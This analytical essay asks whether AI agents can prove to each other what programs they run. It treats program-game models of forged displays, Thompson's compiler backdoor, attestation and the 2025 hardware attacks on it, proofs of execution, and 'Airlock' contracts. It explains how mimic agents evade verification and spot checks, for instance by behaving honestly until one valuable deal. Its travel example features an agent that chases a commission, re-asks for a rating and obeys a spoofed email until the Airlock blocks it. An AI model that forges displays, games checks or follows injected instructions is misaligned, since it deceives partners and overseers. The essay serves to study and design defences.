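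Frank's argument gives some reason to think that a signal people have long relied on is hard to fake, but much less reason to trust a new kind of display. A blush is partly involuntary, whereas any agent that can read an honest program's text can copy it exactly. The overlapping signals in Frank's model are a better match for displays that depend on the executed program in ways a mimic can't fully control than for program text.

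### Gauthier's condition

The philosopher David Gauthier made a related argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared two kinds of people, those who take every advantage they can get and those who cooperate when they expect their partner to do the same. He called people translucent if others can tell which kind they are more reliably than by guessing, but not with certainty.

Gauthier's condition for when a cooperative disposition pays depends on three quantities:

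- p is the chance that two cooperators who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a cooperator fails to recognise a mimic, cooperates and is exploited.
- r is the share of cooperators in the population.

If recognition fails between two cooperators, both defect, and both players also defect when a cooperator recognises a mimic. With the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma table, these cases are worth 0. A cooperator then expects 2rp − (1 − r)q. The first term is its gain from other cooperators, and the second is its loss to mimics. A mimic gains only by exploiting cooperators, so it expects 3rq. The cooperative disposition pays more when

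p/q > 3/2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

If half the population is cooperative (r = 1/2), cooperators do better than mimics only if they are more than twice as likely to recognise one another as to fall for a mimic. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.3, a cooperator expects 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65 and a mimic expects 0.45. If q rises to 0.5, the cooperator expects 0.55 and the mimic 0.75.

The required ratio depends on the payoffs. With the evenly spaced payoffs in 鵜野's version of Frank's model, it would be 3 when half the population is cooperative. It also rises steeply as cooperators become rare:

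| Share of cooperators | p/q must be greater than |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.56 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 1% | 51 |

By these ratios, cooperators who recognise one another 90% of the time must detect more than 55% of the mimics they meet if they make up half of the population, and more than 85% if they make up only 10%.

A perfect counterfeit makes a mimic look exactly like a cooperator, so the chance that cooperators recognise one another (p) is no greater than the chance that they accept a mimic (q). The cooperative disposition is then never advantageous, because p/q would have to be greater than 1.5 even if almost everyone were a cooperator. A slightly flawed counterfeit may also succeed, because cooperators need p to be clearly greater than q.

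If p and q stay fixed, the condition doesn't lead to the coexistence that Frank found. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.3, cooperators do better than mimics whenever they make up more than 30% of the population. Their advantage grows as they spread, and eventually the mimics disappear. If cooperators start below 30%, they disappear instead.

In Frank's model, mimics survive because honest agents inspect less when mimics are rare. Once nobody inspects, cooperators accept everyone, p and q are both 1, and mimics have the advantage again. Frank's mixture is more likely if agents decide each time whether an inspection is worth the resources it uses, whereas Gauthier's tipping point would be the better guide if their inspection routine were fixed and used no resources.

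### The objection that signals cannot solve the Prisoner's Dilemma

*Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) argues that Frank's theory amounts to a version of Gauthier's, and that both fail for a reason Ken Binmore gave in 1994. Defection always leaves a player better off in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so learning that the other player will cooperate gives a player no reason to cooperate in return. According to the article, no consistent mathematics can describe a game in which players freely choose their actions and cooperate because they have learned that the other player will.

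According to the article, emotions still work as commitment devices in assurance games, where each player wants to cooperate if the other does. The two farmers who would both rather build a dam together than stay at home are playing such a game. Emotions are then public signals that help people settle which game they are playing.

Guilt can turn one kind of game into the other. Suppose that each player feels guilt worth 1.5 points after cheating a cooperator, and none after defecting against a defector. Cheating a cooperator is then worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 to the cheat:

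| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 1.5 |
| Defect | 1.5, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player with these feelings now does best to cooperate if the other cooperates, but still does best to defect if the other defects. Two such players gain from being able to recognise each other, because each is willing to cooperate once it is confident that the other will.

The objection is therefore convincing only against the claim that a player has a reason to answer a cooperative signal with cooperation when the payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma even after guilt is counted. Frank's population model doesn't depend on that claim. In the model, material payoffs, which leave out guilt, determine which type spreads. These payoffs can form a Prisoner's Dilemma while the honest players' preferences form an assurance game.

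Programs can avoid the difficulty in another way, because a player that has submitted CliqueBot cannot reconsider once the program meets its copy. Forgery brings the difficulty back, because the player can show CliqueBot's code while running a program that defects.

### Experiments with partly visible programs

Duclaux and colleagues tested how much programs need to know about one another to cooperate. They used a library of eight programs, including DupocBot. CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule and cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. CooperateBot always cooperates, and DefectBot always defects. The others are TitForTatBot and three programs, DBot, EBot and OBot, that each exploit some of the other programs.

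They first let every program read its opponent's code in full, and found three groups of equilibria. In one group both players always cooperate, and in another both always defect. The third contains a single symmetric equilibrium, in which each player submits CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. Both players cooperate in 11 of 18 encounters, and each earns 1.5 on average. In this equilibrium, unconditional cooperators coexist with a program that exploits them, even though no program displays false code.

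Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common, to see which equilibrium each population would reach. Every population became fully cooperative. In some, only DupocBot survived, and in most it shared the population with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. Those two do as well as DupocBot once the defectors have gone, but DefectBot, DBot or EBot can invade a population of CooperateBots, and OBot can invade a population of TitForTatBots. No program in the library earns more against a population of DupocBots than DupocBot does.

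Duclaux and colleagues then moved to partial transparency, where each program received only a belief about which of the eight it faced. They drew these beliefs from two families of signals:

- Behavioural signals treat two programs as similar if they act alike against most opponents.
- Syntactic signals treat two programs as similar if few edits to the structure of one program's code would turn it into the other's.

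Transparency is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. It runs from 0, where the signal reveals nothing, to 1, where it identifies the opponent exactly.

A caution parameter determines how much evidence a program needs before it cooperates. Suppose a program's signal gives a 60% chance that the opponent is DupocBot, a 25% chance that it is TitForTatBot and a 15% chance that it is DefectBot. If the program would cooperate with either of the first two, the chance that its opponent is an acceptable partner is 85%. The program therefore cooperates if its caution is 0.8 and defects if it is 0.9.

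At each level of caution from 0.5 upwards, full cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With behavioural signals and caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for behavioural signals and 0.07 for syntactic ones. With caution of 1, full cooperation required full transparency for both kinds of signal.

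Below the threshold, populations moved to mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycled without settling.

Cautious programs need more transparency because a vague signal makes them turn away genuine cooperators. In Gauthier's terms, greater caution lowers q but can also lower p. At a caution level of 1, a program refuses to cooperate if its opponent has any chance of being unacceptable, so it refuses everyone unless the signal is exact. A more trusting program can cooperate on much weaker evidence, and in these experiments it often did so without letting defectors take over.

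The exact thresholds hold only for this library, and only if DupocBot doesn't find the proof it needs within its limit when it plays against DBot or EBot. Whether it does depends on an unsolved mathematical question about how long certain proofs must be. If it does find the proof, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

These results partly support the hopeful view, since cooperation doesn't always require programs to know each other exactly. But the signals are a fixed function of the program that actually runs. A defecting program may happen to look similar to a cooperative one, but it can't accept a penalty to look more similar, as it could in a model that explicitly allowed forging. With behavioural signals, a program can resemble DupocBot only by acting as DupocBot does against most opponents.

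## The view that verification can close the gap

Outside a model like that of Duclaux and colleagues, somebody has to make an agent's signals depend on the program it runs. Supporters of verification think engineers can do this by tying the display to the running program so tightly that a mimic can't separate them. Another option is to check each action before it takes effect, so the other party doesn't need the display.

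### From source text to action

Consider again the charity whose published code contains a rule to match partners' gifts to a joint fund. The partners read the source text, but the charity's server doesn't run source text. A compiler first translates it into machine instructions. The server loads those instructions into memory, and the program reads its inputs, such as the list of gifts, and returns a decision. Other software sends the decision to a bank, which moves the money. The display can come apart from the action at any of these points:

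| Link | What can go wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | Readers miss what the code does | Careful reading, proofs about the code |
| Compiled program | It contains instructions that the source lacks | Reproducible builds |
| Loaded program | The server loads a different program | Remote attestation |
| Inputs | The program receives a false list of gifts | Signed data from a known sender |
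| Surrounding software | Other software alters or ignores the decision | Isolation, attestation of the whole system |
| Physical effect | The bank never moves the money | Records from the bank, money held in escrow |

A mimic can deceive its partners if any one step in the verification fails. For example, if the charity can feed its program a false list of gifts, it can deceive partners who have verified every instruction. Even if every step is sound, the partners still have to work out what the program will do.

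### Thompson's compiler

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explained how to corrupt the link between source text and compiled program without leaving any trace in the source. That link looks like the safest, since compiling is a routine mechanical step. Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, targeted its login command, which checks users' passwords.

Thompson changed the C compiler so that it recognised the login command's source and compiled it wrongly. The resulting program accepted both the correct password and one that Thompson knew, so he could log in as any user. The login command's source showed no sign of the change, but anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed the addition.

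To hide the addition, Thompson used the fact that programmers write the C compiler in C and compile each version with the previous one. In his harmless example, a programmer wants the compiler to accept the symbol `\v` for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. The existing compiler rejects any source that uses the symbol, so the programmer writes the number 11 into the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result. The new compiler accepts `\v`, so the programmer can replace the number in the source with the symbol. The number 11 then no longer appears in the source, but each compiled version passes it on to the next.

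Thompson hid his attack in the same way. He wrote a second addition that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both additions into the new compiler. This addition reproduced itself using much the same technique that lets CliqueBot contain a full description of its own text. The attacker compiles the altered source once, installs the compiled version, and then restores the clean source. Anyone who compiles that clean source with the installed compiler gets another corrupted compiler, which produces corrupted login commands.

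In a program game, a player could publish the genuine source of CliqueBot, compile it with a corrupted compiler and run a program that defects. If somebody else had tampered with the compiler, the player might not know, and its display would be counterfeit even though the player was honest.

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same attack could work through other tools that handle programs, or through microcode, the instructions built into a processor, where it would be almost impossible to detect. Hardly anyone could meet his standard, since they would have to build the processor too. A more practical aim is to force an attacker to corrupt several independent parties instead of one.

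### Reproducible builds

Two people who compile the same source often get different files, because the compiler may record the time, folder names or other details of the machine. They then can't tell whether a difference is harmless or malicious. Reproducible builds remove the harmless differences. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and build instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy.

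The charity could publish its source with a fingerprint of the compiled program, a short string that changes if even one bit of the program changes. Each partner would compile the source on its own machine and compare fingerprints. This counters attacks on the computers that compile software. Reproducible Builds describes these computers as attractive targets because one successful attack can reach many users. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* explains that independent rebuilds let several parties agree on the correct result and treat any deviation as suspect.

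Debian's *bits from the release team* (May 2026) announced that the project, which distributes a widely used version of Linux, must ship reproducible packages. Its software now blocks new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing packages in its testing collection that stop being reproducible.

This only partly answers Thompson, because the build environment includes the compiler. If all the partners use the same corrupted compiler, they produce the same corrupted program, so their fingerprints match.

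The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a stronger test, which he called diverse double-compiling. The tester uses a second compiler, of independent origin, to compile the suspect compiler's source code, then uses the result to compile the same code again. If the suspect compiler was built faithfully from that code, the final file should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. If the suspect compiler carries a hidden addition like Thompson's, the files will differ unless the second compiler carries the same addition. An attacker therefore has to corrupt two unrelated compilers in a compatible way, which is much harder than corrupting one.

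Both methods establish what the compiled program should be. They don't show that the charity's server is running it.

### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation addresses the charity's original trick, which was to publish one program and run another. The evidence comes from a processor that holds a secret signing key and can run a program in a part of memory that the machine's owner cannot normally read or change. Designs differ, but an attestation usually goes roughly like this:

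1. The maker of the processor gives each chip a secret key and certifies the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. The charity's server loads the program into protected memory, and the chip computes a fingerprint of what it has loaded.
3. A partner sends the server a new random number.
4. The chip signs a statement that contains the fingerprint and the random number.
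5. The partner checks the signature against the maker's certificate. It also checks that the number is the one it sent, so that the charity can't reuse an old statement.
6. The partner compares the fingerprint with the one from its own build of the published source.

These steps show that the program is running on some genuine chip, but they don't show that it makes the charity's decisions. The charity could run the program on one server to answer attestation requests and use another machine to allocate its money. To prevent this, the attested program creates a new key pair inside protected memory, and the chip includes the public key in its signed statement. The partners then accept only decisions signed with the matching private key.

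In the program game's notation, an attestation without this extra key shows only that the displayed program d is running somewhere. With the key, it shows that the messages a partner receives come from d. If the partners' money also moves only in response to those messages, the charity can no longer substitute another program e for d.

Attestation covers what the chip measured, usually the program as it was when it loaded. If the program later reads its donation rules from an ordinary file, the charity can change the file without changing the fingerprint. The same applies to an AI agent whose attested program loads a neural network from an unmeasured file. A thorough attestation therefore has to cover the settings and the network's weights as well as the code.

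### Physical attacks on attestation

Attestation also depends on the machine's owner being unable to extract the chip's secrets. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that broke this protection on Intel and AMD server processors: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three required physical access to the machine and equipment costing from about $50 to about $1,000. In WireTap and TEE.fail, the researchers recovered attestation keys, which let them sign false statements that a remote party would accept. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed the products to resist physical attacks of this kind.

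That reply is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and mainly fears other customers or outside hackers. It is much less reassuring when the possible mimic owns the machine. The charity has physical access to its own server, so it is the kind of attacker the makers exclude. Once it recovers a signing key, it can attest to any program it likes until the maker or the partners stop trusting that key.

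Partners can reduce this risk by requiring the charity to run its program in a data centre that neither side controls. They then have to trust the data centre's operator as well as the chip's maker, but both may have less to gain from the deception than the charity does. Attestation is therefore good evidence against a mimic that can't reach the hardware, but weak if the mimic owns it.

### Proofs of execution

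A proof of execution is a mathematical proof that a particular program produced a particular output. The agent supplies the proof, and anyone can check it without rerunning the program or trusting the hardware that ran it.

In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such proofs to give AI agents an identity. Their example is an agent that buys a laptop for its user from a merchant's agent. Ordinarily, each agent would prove its identity by signing messages with a secret key. But someone who steals the key can use it to sign messages from a different program, so a valid signature doesn't prove which code is running. Lin and colleagues therefore made the code itself the agent's identity.

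Their system relies on a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs ordinary programs and produces proofs of what they did. The owner first makes a commitment to the program P, written C_P, which works like a fingerprint, and registers it on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can easily alter. When the agent acts, it proves that it knows a program P and private data x such that

commitment(P) = C_P and P(public input, x) = y,

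where y is the output it shows. The proof doesn't reveal the private data. A changed program has a different commitment, so its output can't pass as the output of the registered one.

This protection depends on soundness, meaning that nobody with realistic computing power can produce an acceptable proof of a false statement, except with negligible probability. DupocBot also relied on soundness, but its proof concerned only the displayed text, whereas a proof of execution concerns the output that the other party receives.

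The agent also has to prove that its steps happened in the right order. Otherwise, a merchant could receive valid proofs of payment and authorisation from different transactions. Each proof in the system therefore includes a check of the one before it. If a step fails, the agent can't produce a valid proof for any later step.

Lin and colleagues measured the cost on an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory, in a session with two identity checks and three turns of conversation:

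| Step | Time to run | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the user's face | 9 ms | 15.0 s | 14 ms |
| Check the agent's settings | 13 ms | 31.4 s | 28 ms |
| Turn 1 | 17 ms | 40.1 s | 43 ms |
| Turn 2 | 19 ms | 37.7 s | 74 ms |
| Turn 3 | 15 ms | 38.3 s | 93 ms |

Running all five steps took 73 milliseconds, and proving them took 162 seconds, about 2,200 times as long. Checking the proofs took little time, but it became slower as the session went on. The proofs grew by about 250 KB with each step, from 238 KB to 1,236 KB. An appendix to the paper gives a constant proof size of 150–250 KB, which doesn't match these measurements.

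The agent calls the language model as a remote service, and the proof covers only what the agent does with the reply. To stop an attacker from inventing replies, Lin and colleagues add a proof that the reply came over an encrypted connection from a named server. That shows which company's server answered, but not which model the company ran.

The face check has a similar weakness. It proves that two lists of numbers, one supposedly from the camera and one stored in the agent's settings, are close enough to belong to the same person. It doesn't prove that the first list came from a camera, so an attacker who controls the device and has the stored list could submit that list as if it came from a new image. A proof of execution covers what a program did with its inputs, but showing where they came from requires other evidence.

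The timing of the proof also matters. Suppose player 2 commits to CliqueBot but defects against a player 1 that really runs CliqueBot. Player 2 can't prove that CliqueBot returned D, because CliqueBot would have returned C. But if player 1 has already cooperated, player 2 still gets 3, and player 1 learns of the deception too late. The players need an arrangement that carries out their moves only after both proofs pass, or that penalises a player who fails to supply a valid proof.

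### Checking what a language model ran

A complete check of a language model's answer would include a proof of the model's own computation. At the ratio that Lin and colleagues measured, ten seconds of computing would take about six hours to prove. Specialised systems can be much faster than their general-purpose software. In 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) in under 15 minutes. That delay may be acceptable for a large contract, but not for every message in a conversation.

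Statistical checks take less computation but give up certainty. The company that runs the model records each request and answer, perhaps with some intermediate numbers from the calculation. A checker who has the same model picks a few records at random, recomputes them and compares the results. The company has to hand over or commit to its records before it learns which ones the checker has picked, because otherwise it could run the promised model only for those.

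Different processors round numbers differently, so genuine results don't always match exactly. The checker therefore has to allow small differences, and a substitute model will pass if its results stay within that allowance.

Even a perfect comparison can miss rare substitutions. If the company uses another model for a fraction f of its answers and the checker recomputes n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one substitution is about 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ:

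| Share of answers from another model | 20 checks | 50 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Random checks work well against a company that saves money by regularly using a cheaper model. They are a poor defence against a mimic that behaves honestly until one very valuable deal, since the checker will probably not pick that deal. When the promised model produces the harmful answer, recomputing the answer only confirms that the company ran that model.

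### Ruling out a second program

Attestation and proofs can show that an agent runs a particular program, but they can't show that its owner runs nothing else. A mimic could show its partner an attested program that cooperates on the agreed task, while a second program uses information from that task against the partner.

One suggested remedy is to use up the owner's spare computing power. Suppose a machine can do 100 units of work per second and the agreed program needs 70. The partner could require the owner to use the other 30 on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. If the answers arrive on time, little capacity should remain for a second program.

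This method works only if the partner knows how much computing power the owner has. A hidden machine or a faster way to solve the puzzles or run the agreed program would defeat it. It also wastes a lot of computing power and may leave the owner without enough for an emergency. It may suit a short negotiation on hardware that both sides have inspected, but it would be hard to sustain for long.

### Building a successor together

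Two agents could avoid inspecting each other by building a third agent together. They would agree on its goals, build it in a neutral place where both can watch, and give it control of the disputed resources. Each would know the new agent's code because both helped write it. Companies do something similar when they set up a joint venture with its own managers and accounts, instead of relying on each other to run a shared project fairly.

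In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two original agents would let the successor choose both moves. Mutual cooperation gives a total payoff of 4, compared with 2 if one side exploits the other and 0 if both defect. A successor that valued both sides' payoffs equally would therefore cooperate for both. It would not need to read another program, because it would control both moves.

The agents still have to agree on the successor's goals, and they may disagree about how much weight each side deserves. They must also trust the tools they use to build it. If one agent supplied the compiler, it could use Thompson's method to insert code into the successor that the other agent would never see in the source.

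The handover can itself become a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each agent does best if the other hands over its resources while it secretly keeps its own. The agents could limit the loss at each step by moving their resources in a hundred small steps and stopping if either failed to match the other. But this works only for resources that both can see. An agent might hide some of its resources before the handover began, or keep a copy of itself that later worked against the successor.

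Joint construction therefore works best when the disputed resources are easy to count and hard to hide, such as money in a supervised account. It is less convincing for agents that can copy themselves and whose total computing power nobody else knows.

### Checking actions instead of agents

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) try to make agreements reliable without inspecting either party's agent. The parties write a contract that states what must remain true while the agent works. Before each action, the agent must prove that the action will comply. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The agent runs inside the Airlock, which controls its access to everything the contract protects.

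Their example is a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't examine the agent, but it can agree to these terms:

- The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees.
- It may send the passport only to the designated consulate.
- It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. A model and prompt that both sides chose in advance give the ratings, based on photos and reviews.
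- The agency receives €300 when the agent has confirmed bookings for all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa.
- If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

The Airlock holds the passport and the €300 from the start. In the example, the agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent can't prove that it qualifies, and the Airlock rejects the booking. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again to try to get a better one, but the Airlock returns the recorded 5. It then turns to the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books it for €900.

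Later, the agent reads an email, supposedly from the visa office, asking it to send the passport to another address. The agent tries to send it, but the Airlock blocks the attempt because the address isn't on the approved list. The agent also tries to collect the €300 before the visa has arrived, but the request fails because there is no proof that the work is complete. After the consulate grants the visa, the same request succeeds, and the family cannot withhold the money.

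The Airlock didn't need to detect the agency's conflict of interest or identify the email as a trick. An agent could display a completely false account of its reasoning and still be unable to take the actions the contract forbids.

### What the agent has to prove

The contract describes the situation as a state s, which records things like spending, bookings and who has received the passport. A condition C(s) is true when s satisfies the terms. For each tool, such as the one that books hotels, the parties also need a model of every state s′ that can arise while it runs.

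The agent may see only part of the state. To use a tool, it has to prove two things about every active state that satisfies C and matches what it can see:

1. The model allows at least one outcome from s.
2. C(s′) is true for every outcome s′ that the model allows.

Suppose the agent has committed €900 and wants to make a booking that can cost at most €600, including fees. Its total spending can reach at most €1,500, so the proof is simple arithmetic. If the booking could cost €1,200, the total could reach €2,100. The statement the agent has to prove would then be false, so no valid proof would exist.

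The model must allow at least one outcome. If it allowed none for some unusual request, "every outcome satisfies the contract" would be true because there were no outcomes to check. The agent could then get approval for an action about which the model contained no information.

Finding and checking a proof takes time, during which prices or bookings may change. The Airlock therefore lets the agent state how many rounds of routine monitoring may pass before the action takes place. The proof has to cover every change the model allows during those rounds, and it expires if the Airlock doesn't use it in time.

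This division of labour gives the agent the harder task, since finding a proof may take a long search and checking one is usually much easier. The agent can also change its plan at any time, because each proof covers a single action. By contrast, someone who writes a fixed list of permitted actions has to work out in advance every situation in which each action might break the agreement.

### The two guarantees and their assumptions

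Ciliberto and colleagues prove two main guarantees. The first, commitment, is that the terms hold throughout the contract, including while an action is under way. The second, completion, is that under a standard contract the agency can be paid only if the agent has proved that the goal holds. Otherwise, the contract ends under the conditions that both sides accepted. If there is a deadline, the Airlock begins the payment or the closing procedure by then.

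Neither guarantee ensures that the family gets its trip. The agent may fail to find a suitable hotel, or it may find one but be unable to prove in time that the booking is safe, in which case the Airlock would block a harmless action.

The guarantees depend on seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail in the travel example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only correct proofs | It accepts a false proof that a booking fits the budget |
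| Coverage | The tool models include everything that can happen | A hotel adds a fee that the model left out |
| Initialisation and control | The contract starts within its terms, and routine monitoring keeps it there | The Airlock waits too long and misses the deadline |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock follows its own procedure | It checks one booking and makes another |
| Fidelity | The records describe the world correctly | The records show a room that the hotel has given away |
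| Adequacy | The terms express the protection that the parties want | The hotel dates don't match the flights |
| Isolation | The agent can affect the protected matters only through the Airlock | The agent pays for a hotel through a separate connection |

None of these requires the agent to be honest or well designed, so the parties can examine the Airlock and its tools once and then use them with any agent. This is the main advantage over inspecting the agent itself. Ciliberto and colleagues also provide a version of the mathematics in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

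A computer can check that the guarantees follow from the assumptions, but it can't prove an assumption such as that a hotel will honour its maximum price. Parties have to support that with contracts, tests or records from the hotel. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest assigning each assumption to whoever can answer for it, such as the payment company for limits on charges. They leave to later evaluation whether agents can find the necessary proofs quickly and cheaply enough for everyday use.

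### Trust in the Airlock

Before they sign, the family and the agency use remote attestation to verify that the Airlock is running the published software. The Airlock, like the agent, could therefore show one program and run another. If the agency hosts the Airlock on its own server and can forge an attestation, it can run a version that skips the checks. The agency could then read the passport, take the €300 and show the family a false record of the transaction.

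Ciliberto and colleagues write that anyone may host an Airlock, since the parties check what runs instead of who runs it. The physical attacks of 2025 make that hard to accept when one of the parties owns the hardware. The paper also suggests using a host that both parties trust, which would be safer.

Still, verifying the Airlock is a much smaller task than verifying the agents. Its software is open, it stays the same from one contract to the next, and many users can examine it. Its behaviour also doesn't depend on a large neural network that nobody fully understands. But a flaw in a widely used Airlock could affect every contract that relies on it.

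An Airlock could support cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma by changing what the players can do. Suppose two companies would each benefit from exchanging research files, but each would prefer to receive a file without sending one. Each could place its file in the Airlock, under a contract that releases both or neither. Neither company would need to predict the other's choice, because neither could take a file without giving one. The undetectable deviations theorem doesn't rule this out, since it describes the outcomes of a game in which both players can still defect.

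Although the Airlock can check that both files have arrived, a company might have submitted worthless data. The contract would also need to test the files' contents, and the companies would have to agree on that test before either could see the other's file.

### Writing down what the parties mean

Ciliberto and colleagues describe a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. An agent could satisfy every term and deliver a useless trip. The Airlock would approve each booking, because no term forbids it.

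An agent that looks for the easiest way to satisfy a contract is likely to find such gaps. A mimic can propose terms that look fair but contain an omission only it has noticed, so it no longer needs to forge a program. Careful reading would help, as with the tournament program that defected in plain sight, but a contract for a complicated project may be hard to read correctly.

Ciliberto and colleagues propose using AI systems to translate the parties' intentions into formal terms and to search for outcomes that satisfy the terms but would surprise the parties. Such a system might show the family a trip with a hotel in the wrong city and ask whether they would accept it. Reusing well-tested contracts for common tasks would also reduce the number of new gaps. Both ideas seem more promising for payments and bookings, which people arrange in similar ways every day, than for unusual projects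 where nobody yet knows what can go wrong.

Some terms also depend on judgement. The model that rates hotels gives the same answer each time it receives the same evidence, so the agent can't get a better score by asking again. But a hotel can write its description to appeal to that model. Even if the Airlock establishes that the chosen model gave the hotel an 8, the hotel may still be bad.

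## How much forging must cost before honesty pays

Most verification methods make forgery harder or give inspectors some chance of exposing it, but few make it impossible. The undetectable deviations theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that a mimic can switch programs without penalty. A simple model shows how large the penalty has to be to deter forgery, and how much a modest chance of exposure helps. The model is only an illustration, which uses the standard Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs with hypothetical penalties and detection rates.

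### Three types of agent

Agents meet in random pairs and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once with each partner.

| Type | Display | Cost per encounter | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest legible agent | Genuine | c | Cooperates with partners that pass inspection |
| Mimic | Counterfeit | k | Always defects |
| Opaque agent | None | 0 | Always defects |

The cost c covers whatever an honest agent does to make itself readable, such as writing simpler code or producing proofs. The forging cost k covers a mimic's work to make its counterfeit look genuine. An inspection exposes a forgery with probability d, the detection rate, and when it does, the honest agent defects.

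Honest agents also defect against opaque agents, which have no display to inspect. An opaque agent therefore always earns 0. Any agent can choose to be opaque, so honesty and mimicry are each worthwhile only if they yield more than 0.

### Free inspection of every partner

Suppose that inspection is free, so honest agents inspect everyone, and that nearly all agents are honest. An honest agent almost always meets another honest agent and earns 2 − c. A mimic also meets mostly honest agents. It gets 3 if its forgery passes and 0 if its partner exposes it, so it expects 3(1 − d) − k. A few mimics can't invade if 2 − c is greater than this, which means that

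k > 3(1 − d) − 2 + c.

With c = 0.2 and no detection, forging must cost more than 1.2. One point of this offsets the extra payoff from defecting, and the other 0.2 offsets the cost of legibility, which the mimic avoids. Detection lowers the threshold quickly:

| Detection rate | Forging must cost more than |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 0.6 |
| 30% | 0.3 |
| 40% | 0 |

Honest agents can keep mimics out at any detection rate above 40%, even if forging costs nothing. The threshold is below 50% because a mimic that cheats successfully gets only one point more than it would from mutual cooperation, while a mimic that is caught gets two points less.

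The threshold is higher when mimics are common. If honest agents make up a share h of the population and the rest are mimics, forging must cost more than 1 + c − d(1 + 2h). With a detection rate of 20%, the threshold is 0.6 when nearly everyone is honest, 0.8 when half are, and 0.96 when one agent in ten is. An exposed mimic loses 3 points only if its partner is honest, so inspection deters less when honest agents are scarce. A display may be good enough to protect an established honest population but too weak to help a small honest group grow.

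The condition must also hold for every forgery a mimic could choose. Suppose a crude forgery costs 0.1 and inspectors expose it half the time, while a careful one costs 0.8 and they expose it 10% of the time. If honest agents earn 1.8, a mimic earns 1.4 with the crude forgery and 1.9 with the careful one. Honest agents who tested their defences only against crude forgeries would wrongly conclude that they were safe.

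Larger stakes have a similar effect. If every payoff in the game is ten times as large and c is still 0.2, forging must cost more than 10.2 when there is no detection. A forging cost that is high enough to protect everyday deals may therefore be too low for one very valuable deal. Detection is less affected by larger stakes, because a mimic that is caught also loses a larger prize. At a detection rate of 40%, no forging cost is needed even at the larger stakes.

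### False alarms

An inspector can also reject a genuine display. Let f be the probability of such a false alarm. When two honest agents meet, each cooperates with probability 1 − f, so each expects a payoff of 2(1 − f), before subtracting what it gives up to be legible. The same is true of two CliqueBots that sometimes misread each other. If f is 10%, this payoff falls from 2 to 1.8.

The forging cost must then exceed 3(1 − d) − 2(1 − f) + c. Increasing the detection rate d by ten percentage points lowers this threshold by 0.3, while increasing the false-alarm rate f by ten points raises it by 0.2. A stricter inspection that raises both rates can therefore keep out more mimics while making honest agents worse off.

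Suppose a stricter standard raises detection from 20% to 40% but also raises false alarms from 0% to 20%. The threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the honest payoff, after the cost of legibility, falls from 1.8 to 1.4. The stricter standard may be worthwhile if forging costs 0.5, because the looser one would let mimics in. If forging costs 0.7, the looser standard already keeps mimics out, and the stricter one only reduces cooperation among honest agents.

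### When inspection has a price

Real inspections use time and computing power. Suppose each one lowers the inspector's payoff by s, honest agents choose whether to inspect, and there are no false alarms. A share m of the population are mimics, and the rest are honest.

An honest agent that skips the inspection cooperates with everyone who shows a display. Inspecting changes its payoff only if the partner is a mimic and the inspection exposes it, which happens with probability md. The agent then gets 0 instead of −1, so inspecting is worth md on average. This equals the cost of inspecting when

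m = s/d.

As in the example based on Frank's theory, honest agents have no reason to inspect if mimics are rarer than this. In that example, the balancing share was a third of the inspection cost, because an agent that avoided a mimic could deal with an honest partner instead and so gained 3 points rather than 1.

For both types to remain, they must also earn the same. At the balancing share, an honest agent earns 2(1 − m) − m − c = 2 − 3m − c, whether or not it inspects. If honest agents inspect a fraction i of their partners, a mimic earns 3(1 − m)(1 − id) − k. Setting these equal, with m = s/d, gives

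i = (1 + c − k) / (3(d − s)).

When s = 0.08, d = 0.8, c = 0.2 and k = 0.1, the balancing share of mimics is 0.08/0.8, or 10%. Honest agents inspect about 51% of their partners and earn 2 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.5. A mimic gets past about 59% of the honest agents it meets and also earns 1.5.

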